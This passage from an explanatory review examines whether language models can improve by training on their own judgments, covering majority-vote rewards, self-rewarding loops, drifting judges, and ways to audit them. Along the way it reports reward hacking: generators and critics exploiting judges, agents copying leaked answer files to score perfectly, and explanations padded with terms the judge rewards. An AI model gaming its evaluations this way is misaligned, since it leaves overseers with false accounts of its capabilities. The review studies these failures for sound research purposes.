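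### Which results survive

TTRL's rise from 66.4% to 85.2% is weak evidence for learning across questions, because that pairing of model and test shows the clearest signs of memorisation. The gains He and colleagues found from 32 wrongly labelled questions are also doubtful, because they were measured on AIME 2024 and AMC, where Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 had memorised questions and reported similar results for Qwen3. The 13 repaired majorities have the same weakness, since they come from a Qwen3 model on MATH-500. A matching run with random rewards would show how many of the repairs depend on the votes.

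The cosine measurements hold up better. The update from a random reward had a cosine of about zero with the update from true labels, so the agreement between the vote and true-label updates must come from the votes, even if some of it concerns finishing answers. The two Llama models also showed this agreement, and Llama models rarely benefit from random rewards. The finding that small sets don't collapse also holds, since it doesn't depend on better test scores.

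Majority voting has also improved some models outside the Qwen family. Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL raised Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and Mistral-Nemo from 40.8% to 51.0%. In tests by Shao and colleagues, however, TTRL often failed to help models other than Qwen. These gains are also in the accuracy of single answers, which sharpening can raise without correcting any wrong majority answers.

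Shao and colleagues found that true labels had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model they tested. The other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Errors that questions share

The critics' claim that self-evaluation caps improvement at the model's initial bias is therefore too broad if it covers every wrong label. Isolated mistakes can cancel out in a large and varied batch, at least for a while. The claim applies to errors shared across many questions, such as those caused by a widespread misconception or a judge's preference for a certain style.

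Even a trivial error can ruin training if the labels share it. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a checker without the flaw. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

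Majority voting can develop an error shared across questions during training, even if it starts without one. If the model answers "1" to every question, the error has the same direction each time, so a larger batch would not average it out. Confidence rewards favour the same kind of answer on every question from the start. Wilson and colleagues found that the update from length-adjusted self-certainty had a cosine similarity with the true update of at least 0.94 on the Qwen models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

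Prompted verdicts probably have the same weakness, since a judge that accepts neatly presented arithmetic mistakes will do so across many questions. Wilson and colleagues tested a separately trained reward model rather than prompted verdicts. Its errors were far more aligned than those of majority voting (0.054 against 0.0003), but the update it produced still had a cosine of 0.98 with the true update. So at the start of training, even a judge with strongly shared errors can push a model in nearly the right direction.

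## Can the judge get better along with the generator?

If the judge improved during training, it could correct its earlier errors in later rounds, and the model could improve further. In published experiments on text, judges have become at most a few points more accurate. Most methods that train the judge without human labels reward it for consistency, which helps only if its errors are random.

### Two rounds of self-rewarding

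The judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop could change between rounds because it shared its weights with the generator. Before the first round, it had learned from human rankings of several answers to each question. The rankings came without scores or reasons, so an early version of the model wrote both, and Yuan and colleagues kept those that matched the human order. The model then trained on its own judgments for two rounds. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the new questions.

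The table gives the results in per cent.

| Stage | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge agrees with human rankings | School mathematics | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on human data | 9.9 | 78.7 | 60.3 | 35.5 |
| After one self-judged round | 15.4 | 80.4 | 59.3 | 33.1 |
| After two self-judged rounds | 20.4 | 81.7 | 57.7 | 31.9 |

GPT-4 picked the winners in the first column, and by its judgments the model improved a great deal. But the model's answers also became 2.3 times as long, and Yuan and colleagues accept that length may explain part of the gain. They also preferred the later versions when they compared answers to 50 questions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Scores on the two tests with answer keys fell in both rounds. Yuan and colleagues attribute such declines to training questions that had little to do with the tests.

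The judge improved even though neither round included any examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following a marking scheme. But most of the improvement came from the human rankings, which raised the judge's agreement with people by about 14 points from 65.1%, while self-judging added 3. The test used answers written by people, so it doesn't show whether the judge got better at marking its own answers.

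Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERL*, later ran the same method on Qwen3-8B without the human-labelled examples. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for AI judges' preference for long answers, fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.3%. The original loop probably owed much of its success to its human data, although the researchers were promoting a rival method and a newer model may have had less to gain.

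### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that trains the judge directly, starting from Llama 3 8B and the same human-ranked examples. The model writes seven answers to each question and judges each one 11 times. It then takes the answer whose scores vary most, compares the judgments of it in pairs, and picks the more accurate one from each pair. Training favours the judgment that does best in these comparisons over the one that does worst, and better answers over worse ones. To stop answers from getting longer, the loop treats high-scoring answers as equally good and picks the shortest.

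After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without judge training reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about four points. In the first round, choosing answers with a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model gave a lower win rate than using the model's own verdicts (24.6% against 27.9%), perhaps because the reward model tended to score long answers higher.

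The judge improved only briefly. It agreed with human rankings 62.8% of the time at the start, 66.6% after the second round and 63.0% after the fourth. In another test, the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers by the original model, and GPT-4 served as the reference. Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 55.8% to 64.5% with judge training and to 64.4% without it. On a fixed set of 170 pairs, the trained judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time and the untrained one 53.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

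The comparisons mainly taught the judge to give higher marks. When two verdicts gave different scores, the model preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average mark for the original model's answers rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which made good answers harder to tell apart. The model also increasingly preferred whichever verdict came first. In the last two rounds, the researchers trained the model only on its answers. Having the model judge its own verdicts had reproduced the original problem, because nothing outside the model determined which verdict was more accurate.

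### Rewarding consistency

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use consistency to decide how far to trust the judge. They found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave poor verdicts when prompted, so they scored each answer by how much more probable training had made it:

r(y) = log πₜ(y) − log π₀(y)

The current model and the model from the previous round each rank five answers to every question. Let C be the average share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order. Training then minimises

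C · loss(best over worst) + (1 − C) · loss(worst over best)

where "best" and "worst" come from the current ranking. With C = 1, as in plain self-rewarding, training keeps pushing the two answers apart. With C = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for the better answer is 80%. If the rankings agree no more often than chance, C is 0.5 and the model learns to treat the two answers as equal.

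The table gives average accuracy on five tests with answer keys, in per cent, after two rounds of training.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before these rounds | 49.4 | 80.2 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 40.1 | 80.7 |
| Constant C, chosen by search | 50.0 | 81.3 |
| CREAM | 50.5 | 83.4 |
| Outside judge, helped by the correct answers | 59.4 | 82.1 |

CREAM prevented a large loss on Llama 2, but a constant C did almost as well, so most of the protection came from softening the labels. Compared with the starting model, using CREAM gained about one point and using the outside judge gained ten. On Llama 3, the stronger model, CREAM did better than the outside judge. Wang and colleagues also compared the current ranking with the outside judge's instead of the previous model's. After one round, this raised Llama 2's score from the 48.8% it reached with the previous model's ranking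 to 50.2%, and made almost no difference to Llama 3.

In the second round on Llama 3, plain self-rewarding produced a model that ordered only 46% of answer pairs the same way as its predecessor, slightly fewer than chance. With CREAM, the figure was 92%. CREAM's rankings were also more accurate, but they were right on no more than 70% of pairs with a known order. If both figures applied to the same pairs, successive models would agree on the wrong order for at least 22% of them. High agreement is also easy to achieve, because a model that stopped learning would agree with its predecessor every time.

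Ou and colleagues go further and reward the judge for consistency. In their method, SERL, the model writes four answers and compares every pair four times. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, adjusted for length, and the answers are ranked by these rewards. A verdict earns 1 if it agrees with the ranking, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if the two answers are tied. This is majority voting applied to verdicts, and it has the same weakness. If a judge always preferred the more confident of two equally long answers, the ranking would follow confidence and every verdict would earn 1.

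A bias of this kind developed in one test, where the judge came to favour the second position after Ou and colleagues stopped swapping the order of answers. SERL normally swaps the two answers in half the comparisons, so if a judge always picks the second one, each answer wins equally often and the verdicts receive no reward. Without swapping, the fourth answer could beat the other three, the third could beat the first two, and so on, and every verdict would receive the full reward. SERL also ignores comparisons between answers of very different lengths and gives short winners a larger reward. This kept summaries at about 600 tokens, while without it they passed 1,000 within a few steps. Both safeguards depend on researchers knowing which biases to expect.

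With these safeguards, SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the judge's reward, the win rate reached only 54.5%, so training the judge accounted for most of the gain. More consistent verdicts can evidently help, probably by removing random errors. But other AI judges determined the win rates, and the main paper doesn't compare the trained judge's verdicts with human labels, so it's unclear whether the judge became more accurate or only more consistent.

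### What the convergence theorem shows

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* contains the main theoretical reply to the ceiling argument, a theorem that the starting model's influence decays exponentially with the number of rounds. The reward in the theorem is a confidence score, so the result doesn't cover the prompted verdicts that Yuan and colleagues used.

The theorem concerns the model's top answer to each question, meaning the one it considers most probable. Let T be the number of rounds and n the number of training examples in each. On some questions, the final model may give its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of such questions is, with high probability, at most

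1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient, which is large when the starting model spreads its probability over many answers. The theorem assumes that, on every question and in every round, the top answer's probability is at least c and the logarithm of its ratio to the runner-up's probability is at least γ. It also assumes that the model can represent the ideal update exactly and that β, the weight of the KL penalty, is small.

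Correctness doesn't appear in the bound or the assumptions, so the theorem applies equally whether a model's top answers are all right or all wrong. The paper describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

The proof also shows which answers the model converges to. With this reward, the ideal update raises every answer's probability to the same power, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change. Real updates only approximate this, but the proof limits how often the new model gives too little probability to its predecessor's top answer. On all other questions, if δ is below one half, that answer gets more than half the probability and so remains the top answer.

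In the earlier example, a wrong answer starts with probability 0.40 and the right one with 0.35. With β = 1, each ideal update squares the ratio between them. After five rounds, training has succeeded by the theorem's measure, but the wrong answer is 72 times as probable as the right one, whose probability has fallen to 1.4%.

The influence of the starting model's uncertainty fades, but its choice of top answers still determines the result. If those answers are right on 60 of 100 questions, ideal updates lead to 60% accuracy, the same ceiling that follows from Theorem 1 of He and colleagues. The two theorems are therefore compatible, and the one meant to explain why self-rewarding works also describes how the model reaches its ceiling.

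Even with the exponential decay, rounds after the first can at most halve the bound. Since c is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, the starting model gives each of its top answers a probability of at least c, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore no larger than the first even when T = 1. For the same reason, the paper's formula for the number of rounds needed to remove the starting model's influence, log(cκ₀)/log(1 + √(nc)), is never above zero. A sharper proof might fix this, but the current theorem doesn't show that later rounds make up for a poor start.

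### When the judge drifts

Under ideal updates, the judge keeps its original preferences, but in a real network, training the generator can also change the judge unintentionally. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) measured this in models that both create images and answer questions about them. Such a model can score its own image by how strongly it favours the answer "yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt. Chen and Pan call it self-verifier capture when this score rises while independent measures of quality fall.

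The model Scale-RAE was trained with five random seeds in each of two conditions. In one, the judge shared the weights being trained, and in the other, it used a frozen copy of the original weights. On GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, the score fell by 9.4 points with the shared judge and 7.6 with the frozen one. Most of the drop therefore came from the generator exploiting the judge rather than from changes in the judge. A confidence reward made the images less varied but barely affected the GenEval score.

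Chen and Pan tested whether the shared judge had also got worse by having it rank pairs of good and bad images they had collected before training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original judge scored 0.81 and the shared judge ended at 0.63. The training program prevented the model from raising its reward directly by altering the judge, but the judge still changed as a side effect of changes to the generator.

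The frozen judge kept its score of 0.81 on the old images but became much less useful on new ones. At first, its ratings of the generator's images correlated at 0.76 with the average score of three outside preference models. Once the generator had changed enough, the correlation had fallen to 0.18. Chen and Pan also tried retraining the judge between rounds on its own labels for the new images. Agreement recovered briefly each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

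Their fix lets the judge change with the generator for 250 steps, then freezes it and has outside models score one image in 16. The table shows Scale-RAE's GenEval scores as percentages.

| Source of the reward | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 49.5 |
| Locked judge alone | 44.9 |
| Locked judge, outside scores for 1 in 16 images | 54.4 |
| The same, with both refinements | 60.2 |
| Separate vision model judging every image | 56.0 |

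The first refinement has the locked judge also score copies of each image with added noise, which makes it harder for the generator to exploit a quirk of the finished image. The second uses the outside scores on images that the changing judge rates much higher than the locked judge does, then uses the results to correct the scores of other images. Disagreement between the two judges is useful here because it shows where an outside check is most needed. The repair also worked on a second image model, Show-o2.

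The case for locking the judge may not carry over to language models, since *RecurSE* found a synchronised judge better than a frozen one.

### Telling consistency from accuracy

Suppose a judge compares a right answer with a wrong one and picks the right one with probability q. Its accuracy is the average of q over all such pairs, and the chance that two of its verdicts on the same pair agree is the average of q² + (1 − q)².

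If q, the probability of a correct verdict, is 0.7 on every pair, the judge's accuracy is 70% and two of its verdicts on the same pair agree 58% of the time. Training it to always give its more frequent verdict on each pair raises both figures to 100%. If q is instead 0.9 on 70 pairs and 0.2 on another 30, accuracy is 69% and agreement is 78%. The same training then raises agreement to 100% but accuracy only to 70%, because the judge now gets those 30 pairs wrong every time. In both cases, a majority vote over many of the original judge's verdicts on each pair would have given the same accuracy without any training.

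Developers can tell these cases apart by measuring the judge's accuracy separately on pairs collected before training and on pairs from the current generator. The table shows the patterns to expect.

| What happens to the judge | Agreement between rounds | Accuracy on old pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns to judge better | Can fall while it corrects mistakes | Rises | Usually rises |
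| It becomes steadier in its existing views | Rises | Changes little if its errors are systematic | Changes little if its errors are systematic |
| Training the generator damages it | Can stay high if the change is gradual | Falls | Usually falls |
| It stays frozen while the generator exploits it | Perfect | Stays the same | Falls |

In the last case, tests on old pairs miss the problem completely. Zhou found it by measuring the judge-truth gap on new answers. However, accuracy on new pairs can also fall because a better generator makes subtler mistakes. Developers can check for this by having the original judge mark the same pairs. If it does better than the current judge, the current judge has got worse. Without labels from outside the loop, developers can measure only agreement between rounds, so they can't show that the judge in a fully closed loop has become more accurate.

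## How much outside reference is enough, and what counts as outside?

A small amount of outside reference can help a lot. In one experiment on school mathematics, true answers to 1% of the questions were almost enough to stop a self-judging loop from collapsing. But the reference has to be accurate and outside the model's control, because a loop that relies on a biased judge ends up with the judge's bias. Such a reference is hard to find for tasks like judging honesty or the quality of research.

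### One known answer in a hundred

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, the same school problems Zhou used. After each solution, they asked the current version of the model "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, closely tracking a matching run that used the true answers.

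When training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model began writing formulaic solutions, repeating the final answer or calling it "the only logical conclusion" instead of working it out. Adding three other models as judges didn't prevent the collapse, which is consistent with Zhou's results with panels.

Showing the judge the true answers to some of the questions before asking for its verdict did help. With true answers to 10% of the questions, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions, so 1% is roughly 75 answers.

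Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The generator's incentives offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the judge, without the true answer, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for an honest, correct solution and 0.99 for a persuasive wrong one. With the true answer, it gives 0.99 to the correct solution and 0.001 to the wrong one. If q is the share of questions with known answers, persuasion pays only when

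(1 − q) · log(0.99/0.90) > q · log(0.99/0.001)

which requires q to be below 1.4%. If the reward were the probability itself, the threshold would be about 8%. The logarithm lowers it by making a confident "No" very costly, so loops with ordinary scores may need more than 1%.

The questions with known answers also have to be ones the generator can't distinguish from the rest. If developers had answers only to easy questions, the generator could learn to solve those and give convincing but unfounded answers to the hard ones. This doesn't always happen. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that starts from a small set of labelled problems, then labels the others itself. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as it moved to harder problems.

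### Ending up with the judge's beliefs

A judge without an answer key can also bring in outside information, for example if it has learned from more data than the generator did. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model retrains repeatedly on the outputs that a fixed, imperfect judge accepts.

Their simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose the true average height in a population is 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a small sample gives an estimate of 166 cm. A program generates many heights around 166 cm. A judge accepts only those between 160 and 190 cm, and the average of the accepted heights becomes the next estimate. With enough samples to remove random noise, the estimates are as follows.

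| Round | Estimate (cm) | Error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 166.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 170.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 172.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 173.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 174.2 | 4.2 |
| Limit | 175.0 | 5.0 |

The first round removes nearly all the error, but by the fourth the estimate is worse than it was at the start. Yi and colleagues prove that if the judge accepts values between a and b, and the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the estimate converges to

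(a + b)/2

whatever its starting point. While the estimate is below this midpoint, the judge cuts off more low values than high ones, which pushes the average up. Above the midpoint, the opposite happens. The true average has no effect on the limit. If the judge rejects only values that are too high, there is no midpoint, and the estimate drifts down without limit.

The same holds when the model estimates many quantities at once by linear regression. The estimates converge to the centre of the judge's beliefs, and a stricter judge only makes them converge faster. Feng and colleagues had earlier found a sharp threshold in a classification problem, with complete failure on one side and perfect accuracy on the other. But the errors in their synthetic labels were random, whereas Yi and colleagues allow for a judge with a systematic bias.

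In this model, the judge's error replaces the generator's initial error. The critics are therefore right that a bias present at the start limits improvement, but when the judge is frozen, that bias is the judge's.

Yi and colleagues also tested this on images. They trained a model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its own images that a judge rated most realistic. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, the model scored 21.2 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on those 60,000 images. With judges trained on fewer real images, the model stopped improving early or began to get worse. The judge evidently passed on much of what it had learned from the real images, although it only chose among generated ones.

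Their test on news summaries is weaker evidence. Quality rose and then levelled off, as they had predicted for a biased judge. But the judge compared summaries with human-written ones, using the same measure as the final test, so a difference between the judge and the final test can't explain the plateau. The model wrote only one summary of each article, which may have left the judge too little to choose from.

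### What the model can't decide

To test whether a reference really is outside the model, developers can ask whether the verdict would change if the model believed something else.

| Reference | What determines the verdict | What the model can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | The final position | Which positions it practises |
| Program run | The computer running the program | Which programs and tests it writes |
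| Proof checker | The rules of logic | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Document | Text that someone else wrote | The question and the reading of the text |
| Different model | That model's weights | Its answers, which may exploit errors that both models share |
| Written principles | The model, guided by the wording | How the principles apply to each case |
| Majority vote | The model | The verdict, and sometimes the question too |

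The results of AlphaZero's practice games pass this test. Absolute Zero, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, applies the same idea to programming. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes it as self-play on coding tasks, checked by running the code in Python. For example, the model writes a short program and an input, Python computes the output, and the model practises predicting that output. It loses reward for wrong predictions. *LongZero* (2026) traces this kind of training back to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor.

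Many systems only partly pass the test. SPICE, which *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* also describes, bases its questions and answers on documents from a large collection. The facts come from outside, but the model extracts the answers and can misread the text. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a program to write questions about an image and compute the answers, but the program works from a model-written description of the image. If the description says that a red mug is blue, the program will run correctly but give the wrong color. The method reduces such errors by having a separate checker compare each claim in the description with the image.

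DeepSeekMath-V2, a model DeepSeek released in 2025 to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, used outside reference mainly at the start. Experts graded the proofs first used to train its judge. Later, the model's own judges graded new proofs through repeated checks. The expert grades gave the judge a much better starting point than the model's untrained opinion, but Yi and colleagues' result suggests that any systematic error left in the judge would persist.

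In Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), people write the principles and the model applies them to its own answers. The principles are an outside reference for what to value, but the model decides whether a particular answer follows them. Countdown had the same weakness, since the prompt supplied the rules but the model checked the answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept that people still need to check whether a model interprets its principles as intended.

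Even an answer key isn't an outside reference if the model can read it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that agents reviewing contracts found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers from them. They scored 100% on 47 cases, compared with 68% once they could no longer access the files.

An outside reference can also be wrong. In the same project, a software bug labeled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. An agent correctly reported the missing clauses and lost marks for it. The program revising the agent's instructions then deleted the rules about tax. A closed loop could have made the same mistake, but here developers could trace it to a specific label and correct it.

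### Problems the model sets itself

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, describe a loop in which the model supplies both the questions and the answers. Two copies of a model start out identical. One, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the Solver, answers each problem ten times and takes a majority vote as the pseudo-label. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

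1 − 2 · |p − ½|

This is highest when exactly half the answers match. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers matched, and the cycle repeats.

Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, along with the Solver's average score on seven mathematics tests.

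| Round | Correct pseudo-labels (%) | Solver's test score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63 | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the score fell in the fourth. Two smaller models peaked after one or two rounds. All three finished above their starting scores, so the loop helped, but it didn't keep improving them.

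Label accuracy fell partly because the questions got harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. GPT-4o probably also made more mistakes on the harder questions, which would make the labels look less accurate than they were.

However, the Challenger's reward makes unreliable labels likely because it favours questions that split the vote, where the majority answer is least trustworthy. An ambiguous question can split the vote as well as a difficult one, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* reports a similar decline in label accuracy, from 72% to 61% over three rounds, in VisPlay, which trains a model on its own questions about images.

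A sound reference doesn't guarantee faster progress. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Absolute Zero scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower than R-Zero on mathematics with all four models, even though Python checked its answers. Absolute Zero practised programming, which may help less on mathematics tests than practising mathematics. The comparison also stopped after three rounds, before R-Zero's score fell.

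Self-written problems can still help alongside real labels. When Huang and colleagues also trained the 4B model on human-labelled problems after each round, its best score was 2.35 points higher than with the labelled problems alone. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* introduces human data earlier, by showing the Challenger human-written examples and mixing human-written problems into the Solver's training.

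### Tasks with no answer key

Many tasks have neither a program that can check the answer nor a reliable answer key. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues give writing quality, matters of taste and open-ended research as examples. They add that an agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens, far too many for people to grade quickly. They expect models to make the individual judgments in future training, while people design the rules and audit the results.

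Wen and colleagues tried to do without outside labels by looking for the set of labels that a model finds most coherent. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, gives a set of labels the score

α · (sum of log P(label | all the other labels)) − number of contradictions

where P is the model's probability and α is a constant. The first part rewards labels that the model can predict from one another. The second penalises contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples, adds the rest one at a time and can revise earlier labels.

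Llama models trained on these coherent labels did almost as well as models trained on true labels. Their accuracy was 90.9% against 92.0% in telling true claims from common misconceptions, and 77.0% against 78.1% in checking school mathematics. In judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, models trained on the coherent labels reached 68.0% accuracy, while those trained on crowd workers' labels reached 65.5%.

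Wen and colleagues then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. These scores came from another reward model, so they are weaker evidence than the results on tests with answer keys.

The method fails when the concept people want isn't salient to the model, meaning the model wouldn't readily use it to sort the examples. To show this, Wen and colleagues made up a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model had to say which of two poems was better, but nothing in the poems or the instructions revealed this preference, and its labels matched the person's preferences no more often than chance.

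A model can also settle on the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods of this kind on political statements. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, all but one method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Such labels can be coherent, so a consistency check wouldn't reveal the problem. A model trained on them to be honest could instead learn to favour one political side.

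*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the supervision in these methods comes from pre-training. According to the paper, coherence maximisation, debate and some other forms of self-training all pursue roughly the same objective, with the pretrained model as the starting assumption. On this view, the outside reference is the text the model learned from before the loop began. This would explain why the method works for mathematical correctness, which people have written about at length, and fails for one person's taste in poems. For values, it would tend to recover whichever idea of good behaviour is most familiar to the model, even if people want a different one.

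Developers can sometimes use known answers for one question and the model's own judgement for another. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on reading questions with known answers, and also rewarded it according to its own verdict on whether the passage supported its answer. On a separate test, where passages contradict common knowledge, the model scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% when they used only the known answers. On the ordinary reading questions, adding the model's verdict gave lower accuracy, 57.0% compared with 62.1%.

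### Training with an opponent

Accuracy stayed near its peak when Kenton and colleagues also trained the generator as a critic of its own answers. The judge voted eight times on each answer. The generator's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − r.

This debate training raised the peak from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for true answers. It therefore recovered

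(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap.

Some of the stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. A model that changes more slowly should take longer to exploit its judge. But slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak. In a test of successive versions of the players against each other, both players seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the steps.

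The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they may also stop the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. Even with the limits, critics facing a weakened judge invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Letting the generator reply to the criticism made up for much of the judge's weakness.

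The critic's arguments come from the model being trained, so they are not outside reference. Debate gives the model a reason to reveal what it knows about the flaws in its own answers, but it can't help with mistakes that neither the model nor the judge can recognise. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in subjective tasks. They knew the true answers while developing the method, so they could see that unlimited criticism was harmful. Developers working on research quality or values would need another way to find out whether it was harmful.

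### Auditing with hidden answers

Developers can detect drift with a small set of true answers that they never use for training. They need more answers to detect smaller changes in accuracy. Suppose accuracy is about 70%, and they test the model on a fresh set of hidden questions each time. A fall of 20 points is twice the standard error with about 40 questions per test, while a fall of 5 points needs about 640.

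Comparing the judge's verdicts with the true answers can reveal more than measuring accuracy alone. In Zhou's loop, accuracy hardly moved while the gap between the verdicts and the true answers grew from 51 to 73.5 points. If each test had used 100 hidden questions, that increase would have been more than three times the standard error.

Very small held-out sets can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes 100 contract cases, 81 used to improve an agent's instructions and 19 held back. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the first group and 10.5 on the second, which the paper presents as evidence of real improvement. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and repeating a test could change the result by one case. Most of the project's other hidden sets had between four and eight cases, and the paper acknowledges that these could show little beyond gross failure.

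The hidden answers must also be independent of the judge. In another of the project's tests, an optimiser filled the agent's explanations with terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23% to 80%, although the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts. Hidden cases marked by the same judge would have shown the same false improvement.

Developers can also include a few cases that no honest agent can pass. One contract case mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The agents that had copied the saved answers passed it, which exposed them. The project now plants such cases deliberately and treats a perfect score as a sign that answers have leaked.

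A hidden set affects the result once developers act on it. If they use it to choose among 16 versions of a model, the choice can pass on at most four bits of information about the answers, which is very little compared with training on them. Even so little information can be valuable. Shafayat and colleagues, for example, used about 170 known answers to stop training before accuracy collapsed.

For tasks without an answer key, people have to make the hidden set. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth, but the Llama generator that scored highly for refusing requests shows how that can fail. Another option is to plant known errors, for instance by changing a figure in a sound research report or adding a false statement to an honest account. Developers would then know which version was better without judging the whole work. These tests can measure whether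 a judge still detects the kinds of error that people thought to plant, but not whether it has stopped detecting others.
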